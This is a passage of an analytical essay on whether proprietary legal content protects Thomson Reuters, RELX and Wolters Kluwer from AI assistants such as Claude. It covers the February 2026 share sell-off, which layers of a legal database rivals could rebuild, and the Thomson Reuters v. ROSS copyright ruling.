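# Whether proprietary content protects legal publishers from AI assistants such as Claude

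## The February 2026 sell-off and the argument that content protects publishers

Legal publishers sell lawyers court opinions and statutes, commentary that explains them, model documents, and software for searching and using these materials. Three of the largest are Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer. Their shares fell between 13% and 16% on 3 February 2026, after the AI company Anthropic released a set of legal tools for Claude, its general-purpose AI assistant. Investors feared that such assistants would take business from the publishers. The publishers and many analysts replied that the publishers are protected by their proprietary content, which is material they wrote, compiled or hold under exclusive terms and which others may not freely copy. That reply combines several claims, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true.

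### What the publishers sell

Thomson Reuters, based in Toronto, owns Westlaw, an online database of court decisions, legislation and commentary. Lawyers preparing a case use it to find earlier decisions on the same point and check that no later court has overturned them. The company also sells Practical Law, a library of how-to guidance from experienced practitioners, and CoCounsel, an AI assistant for legal research, document review and drafting. The company reports about 450,000 customers across all its businesses, which include tax software and the Reuters news agency, in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Its legal division serves law firms, courts and government bodies, while a separate division sells to corporations. Recurring revenue, mostly from subscriptions, made up 81% of sales in 2025. The company names LexisNexis and Wolters Kluwer as the legal division's main global competitors.

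LexisNexis, which sells a rival legal database and an AI assistant called Protégé, belongs to the British group RELX. Law is only the third largest of RELX's four divisions, behind risk analytics and the scientific publisher Elsevier (Evans, 2026, *AI software sell-off*). Evans discloses that he owns RELX shares.

Wolters Kluwer is a Dutch company that serves lawyers as well as customers in other fields, including health care, tax and accounting, and corporate compliance (Wolters Kluwer, 2026). It sells lawyers legislation, commentaries, specialist literature and practical guides. In January, it made these available to Dutch customers through an AI workspace called Libra (Wolters Kluwer, 2026).

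Thomson Reuters depends on its legal business much more than RELX and Wolters Kluwer do. Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters, RELX, and Wolters Stocks Crushed* puts the legal business at 45% of operating profit for Thomson Reuters and 10% to 13% for the other two.

### What Anthropic released

On Friday 30 January 2026, Anthropic published 11 plugins for Claude Cowork, a desktop application in which a user gives Claude access to a folder and a task to finish. A plugin is a package of instructions and tools that adapts a general AI assistant to one kind of work. Anthropic describes its parts as skills (written directions for a task), connectors (links to outside programs or databases), commands and agents. Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins* lists the legal plugin alongside others for sales, finance, marketing and biology research. Paying customers got all 11 as a research preview, and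 anyone could download and change the files.

The documentation for the legal package, Anthropic's *Legal Productivity Plugin*, is written for in-house legal teams. Most of the work relies on a playbook, a plain text file listing the contract terms the team prefers, those it will accept and those that must go to someone senior. In the sample playbook, the standard position on liability is a cap equal to 12 months of fees. Anything from 6 to 24 months is acceptable, and a contract with no cap must go to someone senior. When a user uploads a supplier's contract, Claude compares each clause with the playbook, marks it green, yellow or red, and drafts replacement wording for the yellow and red clauses.

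Non-disclosure agreements, which are promises to keep information secret, are sorted in a similar way. A green agreement can go straight to signature, a yellow one needs a lawyer to look at particular points, and a red one needs a full review. Other commands report which agreements the company already has with a supplier, prepare a morning briefing, or fill in a templated reply to a common request, such as a person's request to see the data a company holds on them. A compliance skill covers European and Californian privacy law.

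Anthropic warned that the plugin does not give legal advice and that licensed attorneys should review its analysis before anyone relies on it for a legal decision. The sample positions reflect American law, so teams outside the United States have to rewrite the playbook before using it.

The plugin did not come with a legal research database. Anthropic lists ready-made connections to Slack, Box, Egnyte, Atlassian and Microsoft 365, which hold the customer's own messages, files, email and task lists. It lists none to a collection of court opinions, a treatise or a citator, which shows whether a case is still good law. One command asks Claude for a research brief on a legal question, but the documentation names no legal database for Claude to search. Morningstar's analysts emphasized this gap when they stood by their valuations. The plugin competed with contract review and drafting software,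 including CoCounsel, but was no substitute for a search in Westlaw or LexisNexis.

The product was not much of a technical novelty either. Damien Behan, innovation director at the law firm Brodies, called it "effectively a set of prompts" that would work with any large language model (Goodman, *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*). Michael Kennedy, who runs legal technology research at the firm Addleshaw Goddard, told Goodman that anyone could have built the same thing with Anthropic's existing coding tool. He thought the difference was that this product was polished, carried Anthropic's name and was open to everybody. Kozaris, Campbell and Kumaragamage, of the Australian firm Allens, tried the product and judged it well executed for an early version, but they found that specialist legal tools went deeper, suited lawyers better and had stronger controls over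 data (*AI and the legal profession*).

### The falls of 3 February

On the following Tuesday, Thomson Reuters closed down 15.83% in Toronto, the worst performance in an index that rose 0.64%, according to TSX's *Daily Report* (2026). The same day, RELX fell 371 pence, or 14%, to close at 2,214 pence, and Wolters Kluwer fell 13%, according to MoneyAM's *Late market roundup*.

Published figures for the fall in Thomson Reuters shares range from about 11% to 18%, mostly because they were reported at different times of day. Marchese (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*, reported the Toronto shares down more than 17% shortly before noon in New York. RTTNews reported the Nasdaq listing 17.19% below its previous close. Reuters, which Thomson Reuters owns, reported a fall of "nearly 18%" in *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff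 in data analytics and software stocks* (2026), also before the close. Wilbur (2026), in *Anthropic legal tool jolts share price of global legal data leaders*, gave two smaller figures for Thomson Reuters, 14.2% and "more than 11 percent", and 10.5% for Wolters Kluwer. The closing falls, about 16%, 14% and 13%, are the figures to compare.

Thomson Reuters earns nearly half of its operating profit from law and the other two companies earn about a tenth, yet all three share prices fell by almost the same percentage. RELX's percentage fall that day was larger than its legal division's share of operating profit. Unless investors had valued that division far more highly, relative to its profit, than the rest of the group, they were marking down other parts of RELX as well. Companies outside legal publishing also fell. The London Stock Exchange Group, a supplier of financial data whose business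 has no overlap with the plugin, fell 13%. Reuters also reported falls of 19.7% for LegalZoom, an online legal service, and 11.2% for the advertising group Omnicom. Investors were selling companies that depend on information and software, and the legal publishers were the most obvious examples that day.

The shares had also been falling for months. Thomson Reuters lost about 22% in 2025. By the afternoon of 3 February it was down 33% for the new year, which implies that it had lost roughly 18% in 2026 before trading began that day. RELX had almost halved since its peak in February 2025, and 3 February was on course to be its worst day since 1988. Both European companies had fallen by more than 40% in six months, according to The Wall Street Journal's *AI Worries Hit Publishers After Anthropic Releases New Tools* (2026). Earlier worries had centred on startups such as Harvey, which sells AI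 tools to lawyers. Marchese also reported a reason besides competition from AI tools. Adam Shine, an analyst at National Bank of Canada who cut his target price for Thomson Reuters that week, told clients that money was moving towards chipmakers. Many investors already wanted to sell the shares when the plugin was released, so the fall on 3 February is not a clean measure of the plugin's effect alone.

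### The protective argument

Thomson Reuters reported its annual results two days later, and its shares fell almost 6% more on the Nasdaq (Balakrishnan, 2026, *Thomson Reuters shares plunge as it defends AI strategy*). On the call with analysts, Jason Haas of Wells Fargo asked the chief executive, Steve Hasker, what the moat around Westlaw and Practical Law was, and why a competitor with an AI tool could not easily replicate them. Investors use "moat" to mean a lasting advantage that keeps rivals from taking a company's customers or profits. Hasker's answer is in LSEG's *Q4 2025 Thomson Reuters Corp Earnings Call* (2026). His argument runs as follows, with the steps he left unspoken filled in.

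1. Publishers hold content that lawyers need and that rivals lack.
2. Rivals cannot lawfully copy that content or cheaply rebuild it.
3. An AI assistant without the content does worse legal work.
4. Customers will keep paying for the difference.
5. The payment goes to the publisher and not to the maker of the assistant.

If all five hold, a general AI assistant is no great danger to the publishers, and may even bring them new business.

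Hasker was most definite about the content, which he said qualified lawyers had built up over decades, in some jurisdictions over centuries, and which thousands of attorney editors keep adding to. The editors matter because nobody in the United States owns primary law, meaning statutes, regulations and court opinions. A publisher can own the work it adds to them, such as a headnote, which is an editor's short statement of one point of law that a court decided. According to Hasker, most of the value of the company's data lies in these additions.

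He called the content "very difficult to replicate", which is a claim about how much work replication would take. The argument also needs a claim about legal protection, and either claim can be true without the other. Copyright might stop a rival from copying an editor's headnote but still let the rival use software to write a new one from the same public court opinion. A collection might also have little legal protection but take so much work to assemble that nobody tries.

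On quality, he said, "General purpose models cannot meet this standard." He runs the company that sells the alternative, and he cited early sales of a new version of Westlaw and what customers had said about it. That is evidence that lawyers like the product. Showing that the content improves the answers would require comparing the same AI model with and without it, since a specialist product may also do well because of its interface, its instructions or the checks built around it.

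Hasker argued that customers would be willing to pay because lawyers are personally responsible for their advice, owe duties to clients, and must keep confidential papers from leaking. But a buyer can agree that the expensive product is better and still decide that the cheaper one is good enough. Thomson Reuters reports a retention rate of 92% for 2025, but customers made those choices before the plugin existed.

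The last premise, that the owner of the data sets the terms, gets the least attention and may matter most to a shareholder. Deutsche Bank's analysts, whom Evans quotes, assumed it when they forecast that RELX's data would become more valuable as AI tools sought better material. But if lawyers spend the day working in Claude and a publisher's database only supplies answers in the background, Anthropic has the daily contact with the customer and some power to bargain over the price. The question of who sets the terms became more pressing with the connectors of May 2026.

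The argument is only as strong as its weakest premise. Even if nobody can copy the content, it earns nothing extra if assistants do just as well without it, and even if it improves every answer, someone other than its owner may profit. The argument also applies only to research, which means finding out what the law is, and the January plugin did not do research. Hasker made the same distinction when he told the analysts that he had seen no change in competition for Westlaw and Practical Law. He had seen more competition in AI tools that carry out legal tasks, an area he called "white space" and on which the company was counting for growth.

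The bearish argument starts from that same area. On the call, Toni Kaplan of Morgan Stanley doubted that summarising or drafting needs a publisher's expertise. If it does not, such tools could become commodities that earn little profit. The journalist Bob Ambrogi, whom Goodman quotes, observed that Anthropic was now bundling the model with the workflow and "going straight to the customer", bypassing the companies that had built products on its models. Jonathan McMullan of the fund manager Schroders told Reuters that AI lets businesses work with fewer staff, which threatens any supplier that charges per user (Hasker says that Thomson Reuters does not). ComplexDiscovery's *Market Reaction or Overreaction?* (2026) describes a broader fear that the "intelligence layer" that AI companies own will become worth more than the "repository layer" that publishers own. These arguments could all hold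 even if Westlaw and LexisNexis survive. Kennedy, who thinks the publishers do have moats around their content, read the sell-off as "more a bet against future growth than against survival".

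## What legal databases contain and what a rival could rebuild

The argument that content protects legal publishers starts from the claim that they hold material their rivals lack. *Claude Crash Impact on Thomson Reuters + LexisNexis is Irrational*, a commentary published by the trade news site Artificial Lawyer in the week of the sell-off, described the three companies as "legal data fortresses". It argued that they have spent decades organizing their case law and contract data and making it searchable, that nobody else in the market can easily copy these collections, and that the publishers are now connecting them to their own AI tools. The site, which says it owns no shares in the companies, expected Anthropic's plugin to hurt sellers of simple tools that add little to a language model.

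The argument counts case law as proprietary data, although anyone in the United States may copy a court opinion. The publishers had a complete, searchable collection, which took a great deal of work to build. Nicolas Bustamante argues that language models have made much of that work unnecessary. He founded Doctrine, a French legal information company that competes with LexisNexis and Westlaw, and then Fintool, an AI research tool for investors that competes with the big financial data vendors. He therefore gains if the older data companies weaken. His essay *10 Years Building Vertical Software*, posted on X in February 2026, goes through ten advantages that protect software built for a single industry.

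He thinks language models weaken five of the ten: users' familiarity with an interface, working procedures written into code, access to public data, the scarcity of engineers who know the field, and the bundling of many products into one subscription. In his view, four hold up: private data, regulation, networks among users, and a place in the flow of payments. He expects the last, being the system where a customer keeps its records, to erode slowly.

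Bustamante's view of public data comes from his experience at Doctrine. According to gu-log's *The Vertical SaaS Reckoning*, an annotated retelling of the essay, every court formatted its decisions differently. Engineers spent years writing a separate program to read each court's decisions and training models to identify judges, courts and legal concepts. Current language models read such documents without that preparation. Private data, by contrast, is gaining value because more AI companies want to buy it. Bustamante judges data by whether someone else can obtain, license or synthesize it.

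A legal database has several layers, and the test gives a different answer for each.

| Layer | Owner | Who makes it | Closest substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary law | Nobody, in the United States | Courts and legislatures; publishers collect it | Free and licensed collections |
| Headnotes and subject classification | The publisher | Attorney editors | Summaries written by a language model |
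| Citator | The publisher | Editors and software | New AI citators |
| Secondary sources | The publisher or its authors | Practising and academic lawyers | Newly commissioned or machine-written commentary |
| Dockets, contracts and licensed data | Varies | Courts, companies and outside suppliers | Free archives for federal filings; little for exclusive data |

### Primary law

An AI model needs someone to supply the court opinions it reads. Thousands of American courts publish decisions in different formats, and some have outdated systems or have sold exclusive rights, according to Parlow's *Breaking the Legal Research Duopoly* (2025). Parlow, who runs the legal software company PointOne, describes the difficulty of collecting opinions as one of the two things that have protected Westlaw and LexisNexis.

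A venture-funded startup could afford to license a case law database. In 2017 ROSS Intelligence, which was building an AI research tool, paid $900,000 for a permanent licence to the database of Casemaker, a smaller research company. It also agreed to pay $50,000 a year for new decisions, according to Ambrogi (2026), in *As ROSS Seeks to Come Back from the Dead*.

Buying has since become harder. Casemaker merged with Fastcase, Fastcase merged with vLex, and in November 2025 the legal software company Clio bought the combined business for $1 billion. That price covered a worldwide database, an AI product and an established business, so it is a poor guide to what court opinions cost. The purchase does fit the strategy of Clio's chief executive, Jack Newton, who told Ward-Brennan, in *Clio founder*, that proprietary data would decide who wins in legal AI. Fastcase has sued Alexi, an AI research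 company, and Alexi alleges in its counterclaims that only three companies had comparable databases and that only Fastcase licensed its data to independent AI developers in a form software could query. LawSites' *Alexi Fires Back at Fastcase Lawsuit with Counterclaims Alleging Anticompetitive Conduct* (2026) reports that Westlaw and LexisNexis do not license their data this way. Fastcase says its database took decades and millions of dollars to build. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) says the dispute may show how courts read licence terms that forbid competitive or commercial use. A rival can therefore hold a lawful copy of public documents and still be limited by contract in how it uses them.

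ROSS closed in January 2021, after Thomson Reuters sued it for copying Westlaw's headnotes. In June 2026 its co-founder wrote to Clio that ROSS was restarting and wanted the updates again. Clio refused, and in October it asked a federal court to rule that it does not owe ROSS any cases decided since the shutdown. Clio does not dispute ROSS's rights in the older cases. Unless ROSS wins or finds another supplier, its collection will be missing more than five years of cases, which is a serious defect because lawyers need current law.

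The main free alternative is CourtListener, a database run by the nonprofit Free Law Project. Palin (2026), in *Free Law Project Is Scanning America's Case Law*, explains that about 200 programs check court websites and download new decisions almost as soon as they appear. CourtListener relies for older cases on books that Harvard's law library digitized, a collection that stops in 2018. It has the text of later decisions but often lacks their official page numbers, which exist only once a decision appears in a printed volume. This matters because lawyers and judges cite cases by volume and page. About 20 states avoid the problem by assigning their own citations, and Free Law Project is scanning the books for the rest.

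By April 2026 it had scanned more than 200,000 pages, about 8% of the 2.5 million it hoped to reach by the fall. A program called Blackletter finds the publisher's editorial additions on each page and removes them, because publishers sometimes claim copyright in them. Palin says people used to do this by hand.

Other companies already build on the collection. HeinOnline, a legal research library, runs its case law service on CourtListener, according to Free Law Project. Filevine, which sells case management software to law firms, combined CourtListener's material with other public sources and data licensed from commercial suppliers. Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* says the company updates the result daily and was about to add page numbers. CourtListener itself now offers search by meaning as well as by keyword, according to Free Law Project's *CourtListener Librarian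 Guide*. Since May, anyone with a free account has been able to connect it to Claude.

Primary law therefore fails Bustamante's test for a moat, because rivals can get most of it free or license it. The publishers still have an advantage in completeness and page numbers, but the scanning project aims to remove both advantages.

### Headnotes and classification

Thomson Reuters' editors write headnotes for the opinions on Westlaw and file each one under the Key Number System, a numbered outline of American law. A lawyer who finds one useful headnote can follow its number to decisions on the same point from other courts. LexisNexis also writes its own headnotes. Free Law Project has taken a side in the dispute over this material by joining a group of legal technology companies in filing a brief in the ROSS case (Frank, 2025, *Free Law Project and Legal Tech Innovators File Amicus Brief*).

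A rival that cannot copy the headnotes can have a language model write new ones from the public opinions. If it holds 10 million opinions averaging 6,000 tokens (the word fragments in which AI companies measure and price text), the model has to read 60 billion tokens, which costs $60,000 at $1 per million. Opinions often decide several points, so ten headnotes per opinion would be closer to what an editor produces than one. At 100 tokens per headnote, that adds 10 billion tokens of writing, which costs $50,000 at $5 per million. The total is $110,000, about an eighth of what ROSS paid for the opinions themselves. With a model ten times as expensive, it would be $1.1 million.

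Checking costs far more. Having a lawyer spend five minutes on each opinion, at a dollar a minute, would cost $50 million. Checking one opinion in a hundred would cost $500,000 and give a good estimate of the error rate, but it would leave errors in the other 99% uncorrected. A second model could check the first for much less, though it may make the same mistakes. Free Law Project uses a good deal of automation, but in November it asked for volunteers to review part of the data for an unnamed new project and fix errors before release, according to *Volunteers Needed* (Reitman, 2026).

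The calculation also assumes that the rival has all the opinions. Running the model on half a million new decisions a year would cost about $5,500, at just over a cent each. The main expense is collecting them every day from courts that change their websites and correct their opinions.

A rival with ten million sets of headnotes would also still have to classify them. A model that summarizes opinions one at a time will describe the same legal point in many different ways, so somebody has to design an outline, decide where each point belongs, and revise old entries when the law changes. Law360's *Legora Plans 'Full Ontology Of Law And AI-Native Citator'* reports that Legora, a Swedish company that sells AI software to lawyers, has announced plans to build its own classification, a "full ontology of law", and is hiring a team of attorney-editors. Its managers evidently do not expect to do the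 work with models alone.

Bustamante goes further and includes headnote classifications among the industry procedures that a company can now replace with a page of written instructions to a model. This seems to confuse a search method with a finished classification, since a page of instructions can tell a model how to look for relevant cases but can't contain the results of sorting millions of them. But search by meaning may let lawyers find the right passage without a numbered outline, in which case a rival wouldn't need to rebuild one. The Key Number System was designed for printed books, where readers had no other way to search. Of the layers that publishers own, the classification looks the easiest to replace.

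### The citator

Later courts may follow, narrow, criticize or overrule an opinion, or overrule only part of it, and a citator records what they did. *Filevine Takes On Shepard’s and KeyCite* (Ambrogi, 2026) calls a strong citator "the Holy Grail of a legal research platform". Thomson Reuters says that its citator, KeyCite, contains 1.4 billion "validity signals", according to LawSites. The rival citator at LexisNexis is Shepard's. Listing which cases cite which is fairly simple, and CourtListener does it for free, but judging what the later court did to the earlier case is hard.

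A model that reads an opinion to write headnotes could, in the same pass, label how the opinion treats each case it cites. That would produce a rough citator at little extra cost. It would miss decisions that undo an earlier case without naming it, and a single mistake can lead a lawyer to cite a case in court that is no longer law. Language models need a citator too. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that the AI company Harvey found that even the strongest models, when they write briefs, sometimes rely on decisions that have been set aside.

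The established citators are less reliable than their reputation suggests. Ambrogi describes a 2018 study by Paul Hellyer, a librarian at William & Mary Law School, of 357 citations between cases that at least one of three citators, Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite, had labeled negative. All three agreed on only 53 of them, or 15%. Hellyer counted omissions, wrong labels and wrong descriptions as failures, and put the failure rate at 33% for Shepard's, 38% for KeyCite and 72% for BCite. His sample left out the many citations that no service flagged, so these rates apply to difficult cases and not to citations in general. In 2013 Susan Nevelow Mart, then director of the law library at the University of Colorado, found that the Westlaw and Lexis citator systems shared only about a third of their relevant results.

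John Rizner, who led the development of Filevine's citator, ran a smaller test on one case, *Freedom Mortgage Corp. v. Engel*. Westlaw listed 28 negative treatments in reported opinions and Lexis listed 13, with an overlap of about 41%. He concluded that a firm with only one of the services might miss opinions. That risk would be greater for a firm with only Lexis, because a 41% overlap fits 12 shared opinions out of 29, which would mean that Lexis missed 16 and Westlaw missed one. In June 2026, LexisNexis published its own comparison of the warning flags each service displays, covering 1,000 cases that appeared in both databases, but comparing flags cannot show which service is right.

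Two citators with decades of editing behind them disagree this much, so a newcomer does not have to be perfect to compete. vLex, Paxton, Descrybe and Midpage all built citators before Filevine did. Filevine's citator works on a passage that the user highlights, whereas the older services attach their signals to the whole opinion. It follows the citations to the case and separately searches for opinions with similar reasoning. Language models then read the likely candidates and describe the conflicts, rating the severity of each and explaining it, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026).

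Filevine reports that its product caught all 14 overruled cases in a test set, while KeyCite and Shepard's caught none. The company chose cases whose holdings were overruled by later opinions that didn't cite them, which services built on citations are almost certain to miss. A fair comparison would also include ordinary cases and count how often each service wrongly flags good law. Still, the test shows that a model can find overruled holdings that citation-based services miss.

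Free Law Project has not yet released its open citator, which it promised in *Our 2025 Director's Letter* to complete and launch in 2026. In mid-November, Hicks wrote that the organization was still building it and testing it against a set of good and bad law that more than 80 volunteer experts had helped prepare. She told readers to use "a commercial citator (or ours once it's ready)" to find out whether a court has overturned a case. For now, CourtListener's free tool checks only whether a cited case exists, by matching it against more than 18 million citations.

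So the citator protects publishers better than the headnotes do. Companies with far fewer editors have built working citators, but buyers have little independent evidence of how good these are.

### Secondary sources

Legal publishers either own their treatises, practice guides and model documents or license them from the authors who do. Thomson Reuters told investors in August 2025 that it had more than 2,500 legal and other subject experts, according to AllMind's copy of the call transcript, *TRI Q2 2025 Earnings Call*.

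Alongside its citator report, Filevine generates what Rizner calls a "synthetic treatise", which discusses the conflict in the case law around the passage the user has chosen. For a question that court opinions answer, this may serve much the same purpose as a treatise chapter, and it fits the user's problem more closely. But opinions leave out much of what lawyers look up. A guide to company acquisitions, for example, tells a lawyer which terms buyers usually accept and which documents to prepare first. That knowledge comes from working on acquisitions, and the published opinions available to a model cover only the deals that ended in court.

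A general model has learned some of this from articles that law firms put online, and a rival can hire lawyers to write the rest. Doctrine did this in France. Bustamante says that about five years ago his team realized public case law was not enough and began to build a library of annotations, analysis and commentary that nobody else had. He now regards that library as the company's real moat. His example supports the publishers' view that such material is valuable. It also shows that a well-funded newcomer can produce some of its own, although this took Doctrine years and the publishers have been producing theirs for much longer.

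### Dockets, contracts and licensed data

Westlaw and LexisNexis also sell dockets, which list the events and documents in a lawsuit. In federal cases these are public records, but the courts charge for them through PACER, an online system. The fee rises from 10 to 12 cents a page on 1 January 2027, according to Free Law Project's *FLP Insider* (2026). A million pages will then cost $120,000 at the full rate, so copying the whole system would be very expensive. Free Law Project avoids part of the cost through RECAP, an archive to which PACER users contribute copies of documents they have paid for. In its current appeal for donations, the organization reports more than 250 million court records online.

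In November it added Supreme Court filings since 2000, with more than a million docket entries and a full-text search that the Court's own website lacks (Reitman, 2026, *RECAP Grows*). The large gap is in state courts, which hear the vast majority of American cases but whose filings are not collected in one place. CourtListener has state court opinions, but in November Hicks promised dockets and filings from only five states, and these were not yet available.

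Some of the contract data in the fortress argument is public, because listed companies in the United States must file their important contracts with the securities regulator. A rival can collect those. A publisher's annotated model contract is a secondary source like any other. Data that a publisher licenses exclusively from someone else is harder for a rival to obtain, since nobody else can buy it while the agreement lasts. This is the strongest form of private data in Bustamante's scheme, but the supplier can raise its price or find another customer when the agreement ends.

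### What the 85% figure counts

Thomson Reuters told investors that "85% of our content is not publicly available" and that its experts had "created and curated" this content, according to a transcript from the company. It gave this figure as the first reason for its advantage over general chatbots.

The statement is unclear about whether the company counted documents, words or something else, and whether "our content" means Westlaw alone or also the tax and accounting material. On the August 2025 call, the company listed Westlaw, Practical Law and its tax research service, Checkpoint, as proprietary content. If all of Westlaw counts as proprietary, so do the public court opinions in it.

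Thomson Reuters says that Westlaw and Practical Law hold 1.9 billion documents. If the 85% refers to these, about 1.6 billion are not publicly available. Each member of a staff of 2,500 experts would have had to write about 6,500 documents a year for a century to produce that many. So either the company collected or annotated most of the 1.6 billion rather than writing them, or the 85% measures something other than documents. The fact that case law is public has little effect on such a percentage, because 10 million opinions would make up only about half of one percent of the total.

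*Thomson Reuters (TRI)*, an anonymous investor's research file, instead gives 85% as the share of Westlaw's primary law that is "editorially enhanced", meaning that editors have added something to it. The file is weak evidence by itself, but the company uses similar words. According to AllMind, Hasker spoke in February of "proprietary, editorially enhanced legal content".

Both versions are compatible with case law being public, because an opinion with Westlaw's headnotes attached is not available anywhere else, even though the opinion itself is. If 85% of the content consists of material that exists nowhere else, a competitor has to do without it or write its own. But if it consists largely of public documents with additions, a competitor can take the public part and have a model write new additions at the prices calculated above. Investors can't know which is closer to the truth unless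 Thomson Reuters publishes a breakdown by layer. Even that breakdown wouldn't show how much lawyers use each part, and they might spend most of their time in the public 15%.

### Europe

In most of continental Europe, the law consists mainly of codes, and earlier decisions bind later courts less than in the United States. Lawyers there rely more on commentary that explains the codes article by article. Headnotes and citators, the layers a language model can most plausibly reproduce, should therefore matter less, and the commentary that Wolters Kluwer sells should matter more. Each country also has its own law and often its own language, so a rival has to build a new collection for every market and recover the cost from fewer lawyers than there are in the United States.

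According to Bustamante, the French company Doctrine began with case law search and later added legislation, news and alerts, but it came to depend on commentary that it had to create. It also spent years earning certification for its sources and official accreditation for access to government data. A new competitor in France would have to earn both, whereas a startup in the United States can begin with CourtListener.

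This is one founder's experience in one country, and Doctrine's success shows that a French publisher's library did not stop a new competitor from entering the market. On the evidence available, Wolters Kluwer's legal content is probably harder to rebuild than an American case law database, mainly because more of its value lies in commentary that people had to write.

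## Whether copyright keeps rivals from training on publishers' content

Copying a headnote is cheaper than writing one, so the publishers also need the law to stop rivals from copying. In the leading American case, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held on 29 September 2026 that ROSS infringed Thomson Reuters' copyright by using Westlaw headnotes to train a competing search engine. According to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026), no federal appeals court had previously decided whether training AI on copyrighted material is fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The ruling protects the wording of the headnotes but leaves rivals free to use the court opinions they summarize.

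### What ROSS copied

Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded ROSS after entering an IBM competition. They wanted to let lawyers ask questions in plain language instead of composing keyword searches. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote in her opinion for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that ROSS had access to about 10 million court opinions. Its search engine answered each question with passages from those opinions and did not write any text of its own.

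ROSS's software first had to learn which passages answer which questions. Thomson Reuters refused ROSS a licence, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. ROSS then hired a contractor, LegalEase Solutions, which produced about 25,000 training memos with the help of a subcontractor. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, which the writers labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The software learned from these examples to distinguish passages that answer a question from those that merely share its subject.

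As a shortcut, the writers turned thousands of Westlaw headnotes into questions, and the passage they labelled "great" was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. ROSS therefore benefited from both the wording that Westlaw's editors gave a legal point and their judgement about which passage supports it, although its customers never saw the headnotes.

The court keeps the real headnotes and memos under seal, so the trial judge made up an example, which FindLaw reproduces. He started with a sentence from a Supreme Court opinion that defines an original work as one the author created independently and with at least a minimal degree of creativity. His headnote shortens that definition, and his memo question repeats the headnote almost word for word.

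### From the 2023 ruling to the appeal

Thomson Reuters sued in Delaware in 2020, and the case went to Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as a trial judge. In 2023 he left the main issues to a jury, but he reversed himself on 11 February 2025, before any trial. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) explains that he had earlier judged originality by how much a headnote overlapped with the court opinion. He now thought this was a mistake, because copyright requires so little creativity.

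ROSS's own expert had identified 2,830 headnotes that closely resembled a memo question and differed significantly from the text of the opinion. Bibas compared them one by one and found that for 2,243 of them no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. The only factual issue he left open for those headnotes was whether some of the copyrights had expired, according to his opinion for the District of Delaware. He also rejected the fair use defence. He thought the way ROSS's product returned existing opinions resembled the way Westlaw uses headnotes to return a list of cases, as the law firm Finnegan notes.

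The Third Circuit agreed in June 2025 to hear an appeal before the rest of the case went to trial, as IPWatchdog's *Amici Back AI Company’s Third Circuit Appeal of Summary Judgment* (2025) reported. RELX filed a brief supporting Thomson Reuters, its main rival in legal research, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's case log, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*. RELX's LexisNexis also writes headnotes, so RELX has the same interest in preventing others from copying them. A group of newer research companies backed ROSS, as did the copyright lawyer Heather Meeker (2025), who argued that headnotes lack the creativity that copyright requires.

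At the hearing on 11 June 2026, the judges immediately asked many questions about what ROSS's copying did to Westlaw's market, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Hammer Ross Over Westlaw Rivalry in AI Copyright Case* (2026). Ritti and Whitford (2026), in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability*, thought the judges might be willing to settle the fair use question instead of deciding the case on narrower grounds. Thomson Reuters argued that ROSS could have built its product from the court opinions it already held, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*. The court accepted that argument, which also helps any later rival that builds its product from opinions it already holds.

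### Originality and the dispute over merger

Westlaw's editors decide which point each headnote will cover, which facts and reasoning to include, and how to state them accurately in about 800 characters. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes the judges' holding that those decisions show the "creative spark" that copyright requires.

According to Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, the appeal judges did not decide whether a headnote that repeats a judge's exact words would qualify for copyright, because none of the 2,243 headnotes did so. Bibas had held that it would, since an editor still has to choose which words to quote. This has some practical importance because Thomson Reuters tells its editors generally to follow the court's language. If many of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes are quotations, the appeal settled less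 than it seems to have.

Critics of the ruling also invoke merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. Otherwise, a monopoly on the words would be a monopoly on the idea. Dave Hansen of the Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that had filed a brief supporting ROSS, objected in its *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court "gets merger wrong". Headnotes are an obvious candidate for the rule because each has to state one point of law briefly, accurately and usually in the judge's own terms, and there may be only a few ways to do that. In the example that Bibas made up, anyone who shortens the Supreme Court's definition will produce something close to his headnote.

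The objection is weaker against the headnotes that the court ruled on. Each of the 2,243 differs significantly from the opinion it summarizes, so at least two wordings of the point exist, and LexisNexis's editors have probably written a third. Three wordings might still be too few to show that Westlaw's editors had much choice, and outsiders can't judge how much they had while the headnotes remain under seal.

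### Why the copying was not fair use

American courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

ROSS argued that its purpose differed from Westlaw's because Westlaw shows headnotes to lawyers, while ROSS used them only in training. The judges accepted that this was arguably a slight difference, but they looked at what the training was for. Both companies used headnotes to help lawyers find relevant law. The court therefore called ROSS's use "minimally transformative" at best, meaning that it added little new purpose or character.

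Brinsa explains why the two groups of earlier cases ROSS relied on did not help it. Google had scanned whole libraries, but for a search tool that served a different purpose from reading and could even lead people to buy the books. ROSS, by contrast, wanted its customers to leave Westlaw. In the software cases, courts had allowed copying that programmers needed to reach unprotected parts of a program or make two programs work together. ROSS had no such need, because it could have written its questions from the 10 million opinions, and the court held that ease, unlike necessity, does not justify copying.

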